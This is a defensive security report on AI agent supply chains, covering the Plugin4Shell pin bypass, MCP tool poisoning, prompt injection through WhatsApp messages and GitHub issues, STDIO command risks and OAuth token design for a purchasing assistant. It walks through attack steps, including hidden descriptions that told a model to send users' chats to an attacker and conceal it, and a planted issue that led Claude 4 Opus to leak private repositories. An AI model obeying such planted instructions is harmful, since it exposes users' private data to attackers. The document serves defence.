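Pinning works only if the harness checks what it has installed. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents did not do this check: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

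These agents often install plugins from repositories managed with Git, a program that stores every version of a project. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash. It also lets developers keep several lines of work, called branches, and name them almost anything. A marketplace pins a plugin by recording the hash of the commit it reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how an attacker who controls the plugin's repository can get around the pin:

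1. The attacker creates a branch whose name is the 40-character hash of the reviewed commit.
2. The attacker puts different code on that branch and makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the version with that hash.
4. Git finds a branch and a commit that both fit the request, and chooses the branch.
5. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

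Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw, in which the attacker named the branch FETCH_HEAD, a label Git uses for whatever it has just downloaded. None of the affected tools checked after installation that the hash of the installed version matched the pin, which Constantin notes takes one line of code.

The attack could also reach people who had installed the plugin earlier. When a marketplace approves a new version, it changes the pin. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so they would repeat the flawed step without anyone clicking anything, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

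The attacker first has to control a plugin's repository, either as an author who turns malicious or by taking over someone else's project. AIR argues that takeovers are common and cites its own earlier research, which counted 925 hijacked skills used by 134,000 agents. Holzbauer and colleagues found only 121 skills that someone else could take over. The totals are hard to compare because AIR's is meant to include only skills that had actually changed hands.

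AIR's headline claim of "millions of agents affected" also needs caution, because it is better read as the number of people using the flawed software than as the number an attacker could have reached. AIR built working attacks against all four agents, so the flaw was real. But the main version of the attack needs a branch name that looks like a full commit hash, which GitHub refuses and Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow. GitHub hosts most published skills, and if it also hosts most plugins, that version would have worked on only a minority of plugins.

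### How the vendors responded

AIR told all four vendors in June 2026, three months before it published. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared these claims with the vendors' pages in late September. OpenAI's list of changes included the new check. Anthropic's notes for 2.1.179 described nine other changes but not this one, so a customer who installed only announced security fixes would have had no reason to install that version.

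Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its site already blocks branches that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Both statements are correct, which suggests that Copilot users could allow plugins only from GitHub as a stopgap. That would not help Gemini CLI users, because FETCH_HEAD does not look like a hash. Google is retiring Gemini CLI, won't fix it, and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

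AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent chooses what to install on the user's machine. The manufacturer should therefore ask its US harness vendor whether the harness compares the installed version with the pin. The manufacturer can also check the vendor's answer by hashing the installed folder with a separate program. This check would have caught Plugin4Shell regardless of what the agent reported.

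### When to update a pinned component

A manufacturer that pins a component doesn't receive the publisher's security fixes until someone changes the pin. In the case of Plugin4Shell, a company that had pinned Claude Code at version 2.1.178 to avoid unexpected changes would have kept the flaw in its plugin pins. Automatic updates carry the opposite risk, since they deliver a publisher's malicious release as quickly as a repair.

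A short delay before each update reduces the second risk, but more for some kinds of component than others. In the Paperclip campaign, researchers caught the attacker's two Python packages within two hours, while the skills stayed harmful for three weeks. A two-week delay would have avoided the packages but not the skills, so the manufacturer also has to read the changes to each skill.

A workable rule for the manufacturer would be:

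1. Turn off automatic updates for every component it can pin, and check weekly for new versions and newly published flaws.
2. If a fix closes a flaw that an outsider could use, review the changes and install the fix within two working days. If that isn't possible, switch the component off until it is.
3. Hold all other updates for at least two weeks, then read the differences from the approved version before installing them.
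4. If an update adds an outside address or a permission, or comes from a new owner, review it as a new component.
5. Replace any component whose publisher has stopped fixing it.

The time limits are a matter of judgement, and a company with more staff could shorten them. The harness needs a shorter wait than the skills, perhaps a few days, because its vendor may fix a serious flaw without announcing it. The rule can't cover the email tool server, because the US vendor runs it.

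For the invoice-reading skill, the manufacturer would save the reviewed folder in its private registry, record its hash, and have a separate program check that hash each time the assistant starts. The written instructions can stay the same for years, as long as they still suit the invoices. The library that opens PDFs will need updates, because the assistant uses it on files from strangers every day. If someone publishes a flaw that lets a specially made PDF run code, the two-day limit applies. The manufacturer can update the library in its own copy without accepting anything from the skill's publisher, test it on a few old invoices in the sandbox, and record the new hash.

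Suppose the publisher later offers a version that reads more invoice formats and comes with a new setup guide on an outside website. The outside address makes this version a new component under the fourth point, and the manufacturer's rule against fetched instructions excludes it. A valid signature would not change that decision, because it would show only that both versions came from the same publisher, whose identity the manufacturer doesn't know.

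## Connecting to third-party tool servers

The manufacturer can pin the list of tools and descriptions that the email tool server sends when the assistant connects, even though it cannot pin the server itself. The harness could compare that list with the one the manufacturer approved. Two researchers showed in 2025 what an attacker can do without this check.

### From set-up to the first tool call

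A *remote* tool server runs on its provider's machines, and the harness sends it requests over the web. A *local* one runs on the same machine as the harness, which starts it with a command from a settings file. The two programs then exchange messages through their standard input and output channels, so MCP calls this mode STDIO. In the purchasing assistant, the email server is remote and the supplier-database server is local.

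An administrator enters the server's web address or start command in the harness's settings. The harness then fetches the tool list and passes calls and results between the model and the server, as in the invoice check. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the server can also respond to a call by requesting information it needs from the user, such as a username. If its tools change, the server can notify the harness, which fetches the new list.

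The server's author writes the whole tool list, including labels such as "read-only". A tool with that label can still delete files, so the Model Context Protocol maintainers require harnesses to distrust labels from untrusted servers. Tool descriptions are riskier because they reach the model before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that a server can therefore steer the model before the usual security checks apply.

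The arguments of a tool call, which are the values the model supplies, can expose data to whoever runs the server. If a tool has a parameter called "background", for example, the model may fill it with whatever seems relevant. The results also bring text from the server to the model, and a malicious server could ask the user for a password when it requests more information.

The specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. It only recommends that harnesses ask for approval, show users the arguments, check results and keep logs. The author of a malicious server will ignore the requirements, so the customer's protection depends mostly on whether the harness follows the recommendations.

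### Tool poisoning in the WhatsApp demonstration

*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich. Six days later, the company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack in which one server took control of how an agent used another.

The researchers connected the coding assistant Cursor to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own malicious server. The malicious server offered a single tool, which returned a "fact of the day". The tool's description was harmless at first, so a user who read it before approving the tool would have found nothing wrong.

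From the second launch, the server supplied a different description. It contained instructions for the model to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and include the user's recent chats, supposedly so that a proxy could verify the user's identity. The model was also instructed not to mention this. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the model called the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's arguments, and the tool sent the chats to the attacker. The attack did not require the agent to call the fact-of-the-day tool.

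Cursor asked for approval, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a message that appeared to say "Hi". A long row of spaces had pushed the stolen chats out of view to the right. Neither Cursor nor similar programs told users that a tool description had changed.

The researchers attacked their own set-up and report neither victims nor a success rate. The attack leaked only chats that the agent had already loaded into the conversation. Still, the demonstration shows a problem with vetting servers one at a time. Even if the manufacturer read every line of the Brazilian database server and found it sound, a poisoned description from the email vendor could still lead the model to enter a false account number through that server. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the description only has to reach the model.

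### Hostile text in a trusted server's results

An attacker does not always need a malicious server. In a second experiment, the Invariant Labs researchers sent the target a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed recent chats, the message entered its context and led it to leak the user's contacts. This was slightly harder than poisoning a tool description, because the researchers had to make their message resemble the end of a chat record. They suspect that developers train models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

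Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used the same approach against GitHub's official tool server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post a problem report, called an issue, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues. It followed the planted instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the account owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

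This attack was also a proof of concept, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, and it used no bug in the server. The server had access to the private repositories because it worked through the user's account, so fixing its code would not have stopped the attack. The NSA lists the case in its guidance but attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", although every tool in the demonstration was genuine. That wording could mislead a buyer into thinking that genuine tools are enough to prevent such a leak.

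Claude Desktop, the harness used in the test, asks the user to approve each call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers believe careful checking would prevent the attack but suspect that many users choose "always allow". They propose narrower access and a limit of one repository per session, so an agent that has read the public repository cannot then access a private one.

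The equivalent rule for the purchasing assistant would limit each task to one supplier's records. An invoice from one company then could not lead the assistant to collect other suppliers' bank details. The harness would have to take the supplier's number from the buyer's request, because an attacker controls the text of the invoice. The rule would not prevent a false change to that supplier's own record.

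### Two tools with the same name

Suppose the email server and the supplier-database server each offer a tool called "search". A harness that keeps only one tool per name might replace one with the other when it loads the servers' tool lists. A query containing a supplier's bank details could then accidentally go to the email vendor. An attacker could cause the same confusion deliberately by offering a tool with the same name as the one that updates supplier records.

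The NSA also describes harnesses that look up tool names in public registries as well as in local files. An attacker who publishes a tool under a matching name may get such a harness to load the attacker's code. The agency says malicious actors have been able to do this, but it cites a research paper and names no victim.

Tools on different servers can share a name, and uniqueness within a single server is only recommended. The Model Context Protocol specification advises harnesses that combine servers to add a prefix to each tool name. It warns against relying on the server's own name for this, because two servers can use the same one. The manufacturer should therefore assign the prefixes, such as "mail" and "supplierdb". Even with prefixes, the model can pick the wrong tool if a description claims that mail.search is the up-to-date way to find suppliers.

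### Ordinary flaws in MCP software

Some attacks on MCP software don't involve fooling a model. MCP Inspector, which developers use to test tool servers, accepted messages without checking where they came from, so an attacker could send it a specially made message and run code on the developer's machine. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the NSA reports that version 0.14.1 fixed it. A company that never installed MCP Inspector could still have been at risk, because an attacker who controlled the Brazilian volunteer's computer might also have controlled the next update of the database server.

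A tool server for WhatsApp had a similar flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, any program running under the same user account could send WhatsApp messages through the server without a password and read the user's files, including login keys. Version 0.2.1 fixed this. Unlike prompt injection, both flaws have a definite fix, and the manufacturer can check whether it has installed the fixed versions.

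The NSA lists MCP Inspector and the WhatsApp and GitHub demonstrations together as real-world security issues that it says have been "identified and/or exploited". The NSA mentions no victim in its account of MCP Inspector. One malicious tool server, postmark-mcp, is better evidence of real harm because users had already installed it when it began copying their emails.

### The dispute over local connections

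When a harness uses STDIO, it runs whatever start command its settings contain. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* explains that the command runs even if no tool server starts. The user may get an error message, but by then any malware in the command has already run.

This becomes dangerous when an outsider can change the settings. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* traces the research by OX Security, the company that tested the MCP marketplaces, to GPT Researcher, a program that let developers set up their own STDIO server. OX found that people could enter harmful commands through the web pages of several such products. The coding tool Windsurf could be attacked from an ordinary website. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes how hidden text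 on a page led the assistant to add a command to its own MCP settings, and Windsurf ran the command without asking. As part of its research, OX also ran commands on six live company services.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* blames the official MCP libraries, which developers use to build their products. Its best argument is that so many independent teams made the same mistake. It lists ten affected products, although it gives two of them the same CVE number and marks only three as patched. If the official libraries ran only commands on an approved list, every product built on them could get that protection from one update. OX also suggested requiring developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before their software could run unrestricted commands.

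Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this is Anthropic's only on-the-record comment, and that the fuller explanation often attributed to it comes from OX. The strongest arguments for Anthropic's position come from others. STDIO exists to start programs, and anyone who can edit its settings can already choose what the machine runs. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy therefore does not class attacks between a harness and its local server as vulnerabilities. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* cites the security company ARMO, which argues that STDIO is no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package.

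An approved list may also protect less than OX hopes. Upsonic, a product that is one of OX's ten cases, already had such a list, and OX got around it by adding arguments to allowed commands.

Anthropic seems right that starting a command is not in itself a bug. Most of OX's examples needed an application that let outsiders supply the command. But when ten products have the same weakness, a safer default is worth having, and an explicit "dangerous mode" would add very little work for careful developers. The MCP project acknowledges the risk elsewhere. According to the security company Cantina, the project's guidance calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing when users set up local servers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic changed its advice after OX's research and now recommends using STDIO with caution.

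OX estimates that there are more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, but Patch Day Alert treats these figures as unverified. They also don't separate servers that require a login from those that don't. The NSA says many MCP implementations have no authentication but gives no number, so neither OX nor the NSA shows how many servers anyone could use without logging in.

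### What the July 2026 specification changed

Before July, an attacker who stole a session identifier could pose as a legitimate harness, as the NSA warned in May. Removing sessions prevented this attack but shifted some of the risk to the identifiers that now pass through the model's context. If a server has no login, anyone who has such an identifier can use it, and an attacker could get one from the model through prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol specification advises making these identifiers hard to guess and letting them expire.

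Servers are no longer allowed to give different tool lists to different connections unless the callers' permissions differ. This should make it easier to compare a list with an approved copy, though a malicious server can break the rule. Servers can also question the user only while handling a request, so users should no longer get unprompted questions.

The Model Context Protocol project (2026) has added stricter checks on login services, which prevent a harness from reusing one service's credentials with another. It has also begun to retire sampling, a feature that let a server use the harness's model to generate text. Existing software can keep using sampling for at least twelve months. These changes make connections safer, but a poisoned description or a hostile GitHub issue would still reach the model.

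### The NSA's recommendations

The NSA (2026) published its MCP guidance on 20 May, before the new specification. It makes nine recommendations, in this order:

1. **Choose maintained projects.** Many popular tool servers no longer have active maintainers. Companies should give MCP code their strictest review and run servers locally where possible.
2. **Set trust boundaries.** Keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, be careful with tools that an agent discovers by itself, and use an outgoing proxy that permits only listed addresses.
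3. **Validate parameters.** Check each argument's form, range and size, and whether it makes sense for the task. Don't pass on arguments whose origin is unclear.
4. **Sandbox the tools.** Use the operating system's controls to deny each tool the files and networks it doesn't need.
5. **Sign sensitive messages.** Add a signature, an expiry time and protection against someone sending the same message twice.
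6. **Filter outputs.** Treat every result as untrusted, even from a vetted tool, and check it for injected instructions before the next step.
7. **Keep logs.** Record every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and send the records to the company's security monitoring system.
8. **Track and patch flaws.** Keep an inventory of MCP components and their versions, and follow announcements of new vulnerabilities.
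9. **Scan the local network.** Look regularly for MCP servers that employees have set up without approval or without a login.

The NSA does not report tests of these measures, so we can't tell from its list how much each one helps. Signing messages is probably the least urgent for the manufacturer. MCP has no built-in message signatures, so both ends would need extra software. Signing also would not have stopped the malicious WhatsApp description, which would have carried a valid signature from its author. Signing adds little for a local server that runs on the same machine as the harness.

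As with skill scanners, an attacker can evade an output filter by rewording an instruction until it passes. Checking a tool call's arguments is more dependable where the company can write a definite rule, such as requiring that a supplier number already exist.

### What a gateway can enforce

A *gateway* is a program between the harness and its tool servers that passes on only what the company's rules allow. It can restrict the assistant to approved servers and tools, limit how often the assistant calls them, and keep the logs in one place. PolicyLayer, which sells such controls, recommends requiring new approval whenever a server changes its tool list and showing users the full tool descriptions, which many harnesses cut short.

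The July specification makes part of this easier by putting the tool's name in a header of each web request, outside the message. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, gateways can use the header to decide whether to allow a call. Servers must reject a request if its header and message don't match, but a malicious server might not, so a gateway in front of an untrusted server should also read the message.

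Server authors can also mark certain arguments to be copied into headers. The specification advises against this for passwords and personal data, because other systems that handle the traffic can read the headers. The manufacturer should check that the email vendor hasn't marked any sensitive fields for copying.

The gateway's value differs between the attacks:

| Attack | What a gateway can do | What can still get through |
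| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned description | Block any description that differs from the approved copy | A poisoned description that somebody approved |
| Hostile text in results | Limit which records one task can combine, and search results for suspicious text | Instructions that stay within the permitted records and pass the filter |
| Two tools with one name | Add the company's own prefix to each name | A description that persuades the model to choose the wrong tool |
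| Flaw in a server | Reject malformed arguments and keep strangers away from the server | Harmful arguments that look valid, or an attack from the same machine |

MCP no longer has sessions, so the gateway can enforce a rule such as one repository per session only if the harness indicates which calls belong to the same task. Local servers' messages can also bypass the gateway because they do not cross the network. One solution is for the harness to start the gateway, which then starts the local server.

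The NSA considers MCP-aware proxies limited and "still maturing", and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. Like a model router, a gateway also reads everything that passes through it, so a manufacturer that rents one has another company to list in its inventory. For a workflow with only two tool servers, a short program that compares tool lists and an ordinary outgoing proxy may provide most of the benefit of a gateway.

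### Connecting the supplier-database server

The manufacturer should first decide whether to use the volunteer's server. The assistant needs to find a supplier, look up an order and update contact details. A programmer who knows the database might write a server with tools for those three tasks in a few days, and the manufacturer would no longer depend on one person's account. If the manufacturer keeps the volunteer's server, it should review the code, save an approved copy and check whether the volunteer has responded to past reports of flaws.

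The start command should use the full path to that saved copy. Some common commands download the newest version each time they run, which would undo the pinning. Only an administrator should be able to edit the settings file. If the assistant can write to it, a malicious invoice could do what the hidden web page did in Windsurf.

Before the first real use, someone should read the complete tool list in its raw form and save it with its hash. A separate program can compare the current list with the saved one each time the assistant connects, and stop the workflow if anything differs. The manufacturer should do the same for the email server. A change may only correct a spelling mistake, but a person should review it before the model receives the new description.

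The manufacturer can hide every tool the assistant doesn't need, especially one that runs any database command the model writes. It can also limit what each remaining tool accepts and returns. The look-up tool should accept only an existing supplier number and return named fields, leaving out free-text notes, where someone might have planted an instruction. The contact-details tool should have no field for a bank account.

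The server should run under its own user account on the manufacturer's machine, with access only to the database. This would protect the harness's files if the volunteer's next update turned out to be malicious. The logs should record each call's arguments and the fields that changed, so the accounts department can trace an altered record to the invoice the assistant was handling at the time.

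## Giving agents identities and permissions across organisations

A separate user account limits what the database server can reach on the manufacturer's machine. The email tool server runs in its vendor's cloud, where the manufacturer can't restrict it this way. Instead, the manufacturer grants a permission that limits which mailbox the assistant can open, what it can do there, and for how long.

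### How a low-risk tool gains an agent's authority

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives an example of the confused deputy problem. An organisation gives an update agent write access to every company device so it can install security patches. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks the employee's permissions.

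In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker approves payments through a compromised minor tool. The organisation had given its procurement agent broad access to avoid friction, and had reviewed the agent's permissions only when it was first deployed. Other agents had also come to trust whatever the procurement agent produced. The attacker doesn't need a password for the payment system because the agent will carry out carefully worded requests.

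Such a payment looks normal in the logs to anyone who doesn't know what prompted it, so the manufacturer's logs should also link each action to a buyer's request.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, even after an attacker has compromised its scheduling tool. The agencies recommend rechecking permissions at every request. This helps when permissions have changed, but the check will still approve any request that an overly broad permission allows.

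### How the assistant gets an access token

The manufacturer could give the assistant the mailbox password, but the assistant could then do everything the mailbox's owner can. OAuth, the standard that MCP builds on, replaces the password with an *access token*, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service with stated permissions, called *scopes*. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a harness obtains one. For the email tool server, the steps are:

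1. The harness sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and tells the harness where to find the login service that issues its tokens. It can also list the scopes the harness needs, such as reading mail.
2. The harness creates a random secret and opens the login service in an employee's browser. The request names the tool server and the scopes, and includes a hash of the secret.
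3. The employee logs in and approves. The login service sends a one-time code to the harness through the browser.
4. The harness checks which login service the reply came from, then sends that service the code and the secret. A thief who intercepted only the code could not use it.
5. The login service returns an access token and sometimes a *refresh token*, with which the harness can get new access tokens without asking the employee again.
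6. The harness attaches the access token to every request, and the tool server checks it each time.

The harness adds the token after the model proposes a call, so the model never needs it. Keeping tokens out of the context prevents a prompt injection from getting the model to reveal them. But OAuth doesn't protect against hijacking. If a malicious invoice leads the model to propose emailing a stranger, the harness attaches a valid token to that call too.

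Tokens can also gain permissions over time. When an action needs a scope that the token lacks, the harness can request a broader token. The specification recommends including the old scopes in the request so that earlier work doesn't fail. After a few months, one token could carry every permission the assistant has ever needed. Using separate tokens for reading and sending mail would prevent some of this buildup.

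### Why a token should name one service

Most services accept an access token from whoever presents it. If several services accepted the same token, a dishonest email vendor could use the one it receives from the assistant to open the manufacturer's document store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the harness to name the tool server when it requests a token, and the tool server to reject tokens meant for any other service. This only works if the login service supports tokens tied to one service.

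If a separate provider hosts the manufacturer's mailbox, the email tool server has to log in to that provider, and a careless programmer might have it forward the assistant's token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* warns that the provider's logs may then attribute the request to the wrong party, and that request limits that depend on knowing the caller may stop working. Someone with a stolen token could also use the tool server to reach the mailbox. MCP therefore forbids forwarding, and the tool server must get its own token from the mail provider.

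A tool server with its own token can still become a confused deputy. Some tool servers log in to another service under one identity for all their users. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the approval page next time. An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with the tool server and sending the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service detects the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access in the user's name.

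To prevent this, the tool server must show its own approval page for each new program. The manufacturer can test this by connecting a second harness to the email server and checking whether a new approval page appears.

### What short lifetimes and revocation achieve

If an access token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most, even if nobody notices the theft. *Revocation*, or cancelling a token early, helps only after somebody notices the theft. Some services also check tokens without contacting the login service, so a revoked token may keep working there until it expires.

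A thief who steals a refresh token can get around the short lifetime of access tokens by repeatedly requesting new ones. One defence is *rotation*, in which the login service issues a new refresh token at each use and stops accepting the old one. If a thief and the harness both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails. This shows that two parties hold the token, and the login service can then cancel the whole series.

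### What the MCP specification requires

The current specification makes authorisation optional, so a tool server with no login at all still complies with it. The requirements in this table apply only to products that adopt MCP's OAuth scheme:

| Protection | Status in the July 2026 specification |
| --- | --- |
| Harness names the tool server when it requests a token | Required |
| Tool server rejects tokens meant for other services | Required |
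| Tool server does not forward the harness's token | Required |
| Harness protects the one-time code with a secret | Required |
| Harness keeps its credentials for each login service separate | Required |
| Harness checks which login service sent a reply | Required if the reply names the service, which is itself only recommended |
| Login service rotates refresh tokens | Required for programs that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop |
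| Access tokens expire quickly | Recommended |
| Harness requests only the scopes it needs | Recommended |
| Tokens can be revoked | Left to the login service |

The NSA complained in May that the core specification did not require any management of a token's lifetime. The July text requires token rotation for some programs, but a login service could still issue access tokens that last a year without breaking any requirement. The manufacturer should ask the email vendor how long its tokens last and how to revoke them.

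*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six authorisation changes in the July revision of MCP, all of which apply established OAuth practice to agents that deal with many tool servers and login services, often in different organisations. A company that already runs a login system for its employees can therefore build on that system.

Local tool servers are outside the scheme. Under the specification, they should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the machine where they run. The supplier-database server is local, so it would typically use a database password that stays valid until someone changes it. None of the token protections in the table apply to that password, so the manufacturer has to restrict the database account.

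### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers showed how much access the tokens held by one vendor can give. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had given Drift OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases.

The attackers started with Salesloft's systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that they had access to its GitHub account between March and June, downloaded content from several repositories and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens, which were refresh tokens according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group.

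From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and CyberScoop reports that hundreds lost data. According to the security company Wiz, the attackers also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through a related product, Drift Email.

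Customers took days to learn of the theft. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked them on 20 August to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but did not say that tokens had been stolen. The internet company Cloudflare heard on 23 August, six days after the attackers had finished copying its data, according to dates in The Record. Google warned the public on 26 August.

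The theft also exposed credentials for other systems. Cloudflare searched the stolen support records and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. It warned customers to treat any password or token they had ever sent to its support team as compromised.

The attackers had stolen tokens, so they did not have to fool Drift's AI or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Tying each token to one service would not have stopped them, because they used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Short-lived access tokens would have done little, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Narrower scopes would have reduced what each customer lost, and the attackers did lose access once the companies revoked the tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance says that monitoring failed because the activity came from a trusted integration that customers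 had already approved. The logs in the procurement scenario have the same weakness.

### Ways to identify an agent to another organisation

When the purchasing assistant asks the Japanese supplier's agent for a quotation, each company has to decide who it is dealing with. There are four common ways for an agent to identify itself:

| Method | What the other side can verify | What it cannot verify |
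| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared account | The caller has the account's password or key | Which person or agent is calling |
| User's delegated identity | A named user approved access with certain scopes | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| Agent's own identity | The caller holds the key that belongs to this agent | Which person the agent is acting for, unless the request also proves that |
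| Signed agent card | The holder of the signing key approved this description, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the description is true, or which model is behind it |

Having several agents share one account is the weakest choice. The agencies warn that attackers can steal credentials when organisations share them among agents or never change them. If five agents use one account and one of them misbehaves, the supplier can't tell which one it was and has to block all five.

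When an agent uses a buyer's delegated identity, the supplier knows which buyer is responsible but can find it hard to distinguish the agent's actions from the buyer's own. The agent may also have far more access than its task needs, as when the GitHub tool server could read every private repository its user could. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own keys or certificates, and refusing any agent that is missing from a trusted registry. For the purchasing assistant, the best arrangement would combine both identities, so that the supplier can verify which agent sent each request and which buyer it is acting for.

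A2A allows an agent's owner to sign its agent card. As with a signed skill, the manufacturer has to know the signer's public key beforehand. The two companies could exchange keys when they sign the supply contract. Even then, someone at the supplier could have falsely written "does not share data with third parties" on the card.

None of the four methods shows that an agent has not been hijacked. The agencies also suggest *attestation*, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would expose a tampered harness, but an agent hijacked by a malicious invoice would still pass, because it is running its normal code with its own keys.

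### Standards for agents that work without a person present

The steps for getting a token assume that an employee is available to click "approve". In its August 2026 roadmap, the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud while the user is away, or that hand part of a task to another agent. It wants tool servers to have a standard way to recognise such agents, to replace long-lived tokens and keys that people paste into settings. Much of this is still planned work:

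- **Proof of possession.** With a method called DPoP, a token works only together with a secret key that the harness holds. A thief who copies the token alone can't use it. In a case like Drift, this would help only if the attackers could not also take the keys from the same cloud environment.
- **Workload identity.** A program gets a short-lived credential from the platform it runs on, and other organisations agree to accept that platform's word for who it is. Nobody has to store a permanent password for the program.
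- **Token exchange.** An agent trades its token for another, which can be narrower, before passing work to a second agent. The purchasing assistant could give a helper permission to read one invoice without giving it the whole mailbox.

The project is working on these with two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One group maintains OAuth, and the other, WIMSE, works on identities for programs. MCP also uses OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's login standard, as one way for a harness to find out how a login service works.

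Access control within a single company is further along. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that the project now calls stable, lets a company's own login system decide which tools its employees' agents may use. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes the change, under the name Cross App Access, as moving authorisation from the individual to the organisation. Auth0 sells login software and so has an interest in the change, but the advantage is plausible because an administrator could then withdraw an agent's access in one place. The Japanese supplier and a German company would still have to agree between themselves on what the supplier should accept from the German company's agent.

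### Permissions for the purchasing assistant

Suppose the manufacturer set up the assistant quickly, with one email token for the whole purchasing mailbox and one database account that can change any supplier record. Under *least privilege*, each component gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The permissions could change as follows:

| Task | Before | After | What enforces the new limit |
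| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read invoices | Read the whole purchasing mailbox | Read a separate invoice mailbox that keeps mail for ten working days | The mail provider |
| Email suppliers | Send to anyone, using the same token | Send only to listed supplier addresses, using a separate token that cannot read mail | The mail provider |
| Look up suppliers and orders | Read all fields | Read names, contact details and orders | The database account |
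| Update contact details | Change any field | Change phone numbers and postal addresses; a buyer enters new email addresses | The database account |
| Change bank details | Allowed | Not allowed; only the accounts department can do it | The database account |
| Answer the Japanese supplier's agent | Send whatever it asks for | Send the item, quantity, delivery place and date for an open request | The harness |

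The assistant doesn't need to read bank details, because the accounts department pays into the account shown in the database. A false account number on an invoice does no harm unless someone copies it into the database.

The last column matters because a thief can use a stolen token without going through the manufacturer's harness or gateway. Only limits that the mail provider or the database enforces would still apply. Many mail services can't restrict a token to one folder, so the table gives invoices their own mailbox.

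The Japanese supplier's agent gets no token for any of the manufacturer's systems. It may ask for details missing from an open quotation request, such as the grade of steel, and a buyer can add details that are not on the list. It may also return a price and a delivery date. If it asks for another supplier's price or for payments to go to a new account, the harness passes the message to a buyer, even if it has verified the agent's identity, since someone may have hijacked the agent.

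To see how this would affect a theft, assume that the purchasing mailbox receives 60 emails per working day, 20 of them invoices, and holds five years of mail. At 250 working days a year, that is about 75,000 messages, while the invoice mailbox would hold about 200. Assume also that the database lists 1,200 suppliers and that the new access tokens last an hour.

| Stolen credential | Exposure before | Exposure after |
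| --- | --- | --- |
| Token for reading mail | 75,000 messages, and the ability to send mail to anyone, until someone revokes the token | 200 messages, for up to an hour |
| Token for sending mail | The same token as above | Messages to listed suppliers in the department's name, for up to an hour |
| Database password | All records of 1,200 suppliers, with the power to redirect every payment | Names, contact details and orders of 1,200 suppliers, with the power to change phone numbers and postal addresses |

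If the thief also took the refresh token for the invoice mailbox, the one-hour limit would no longer apply, and the thief could read about 20 new invoices each working day until someone revoked the token. The thief still could not read the older purchasing mail.

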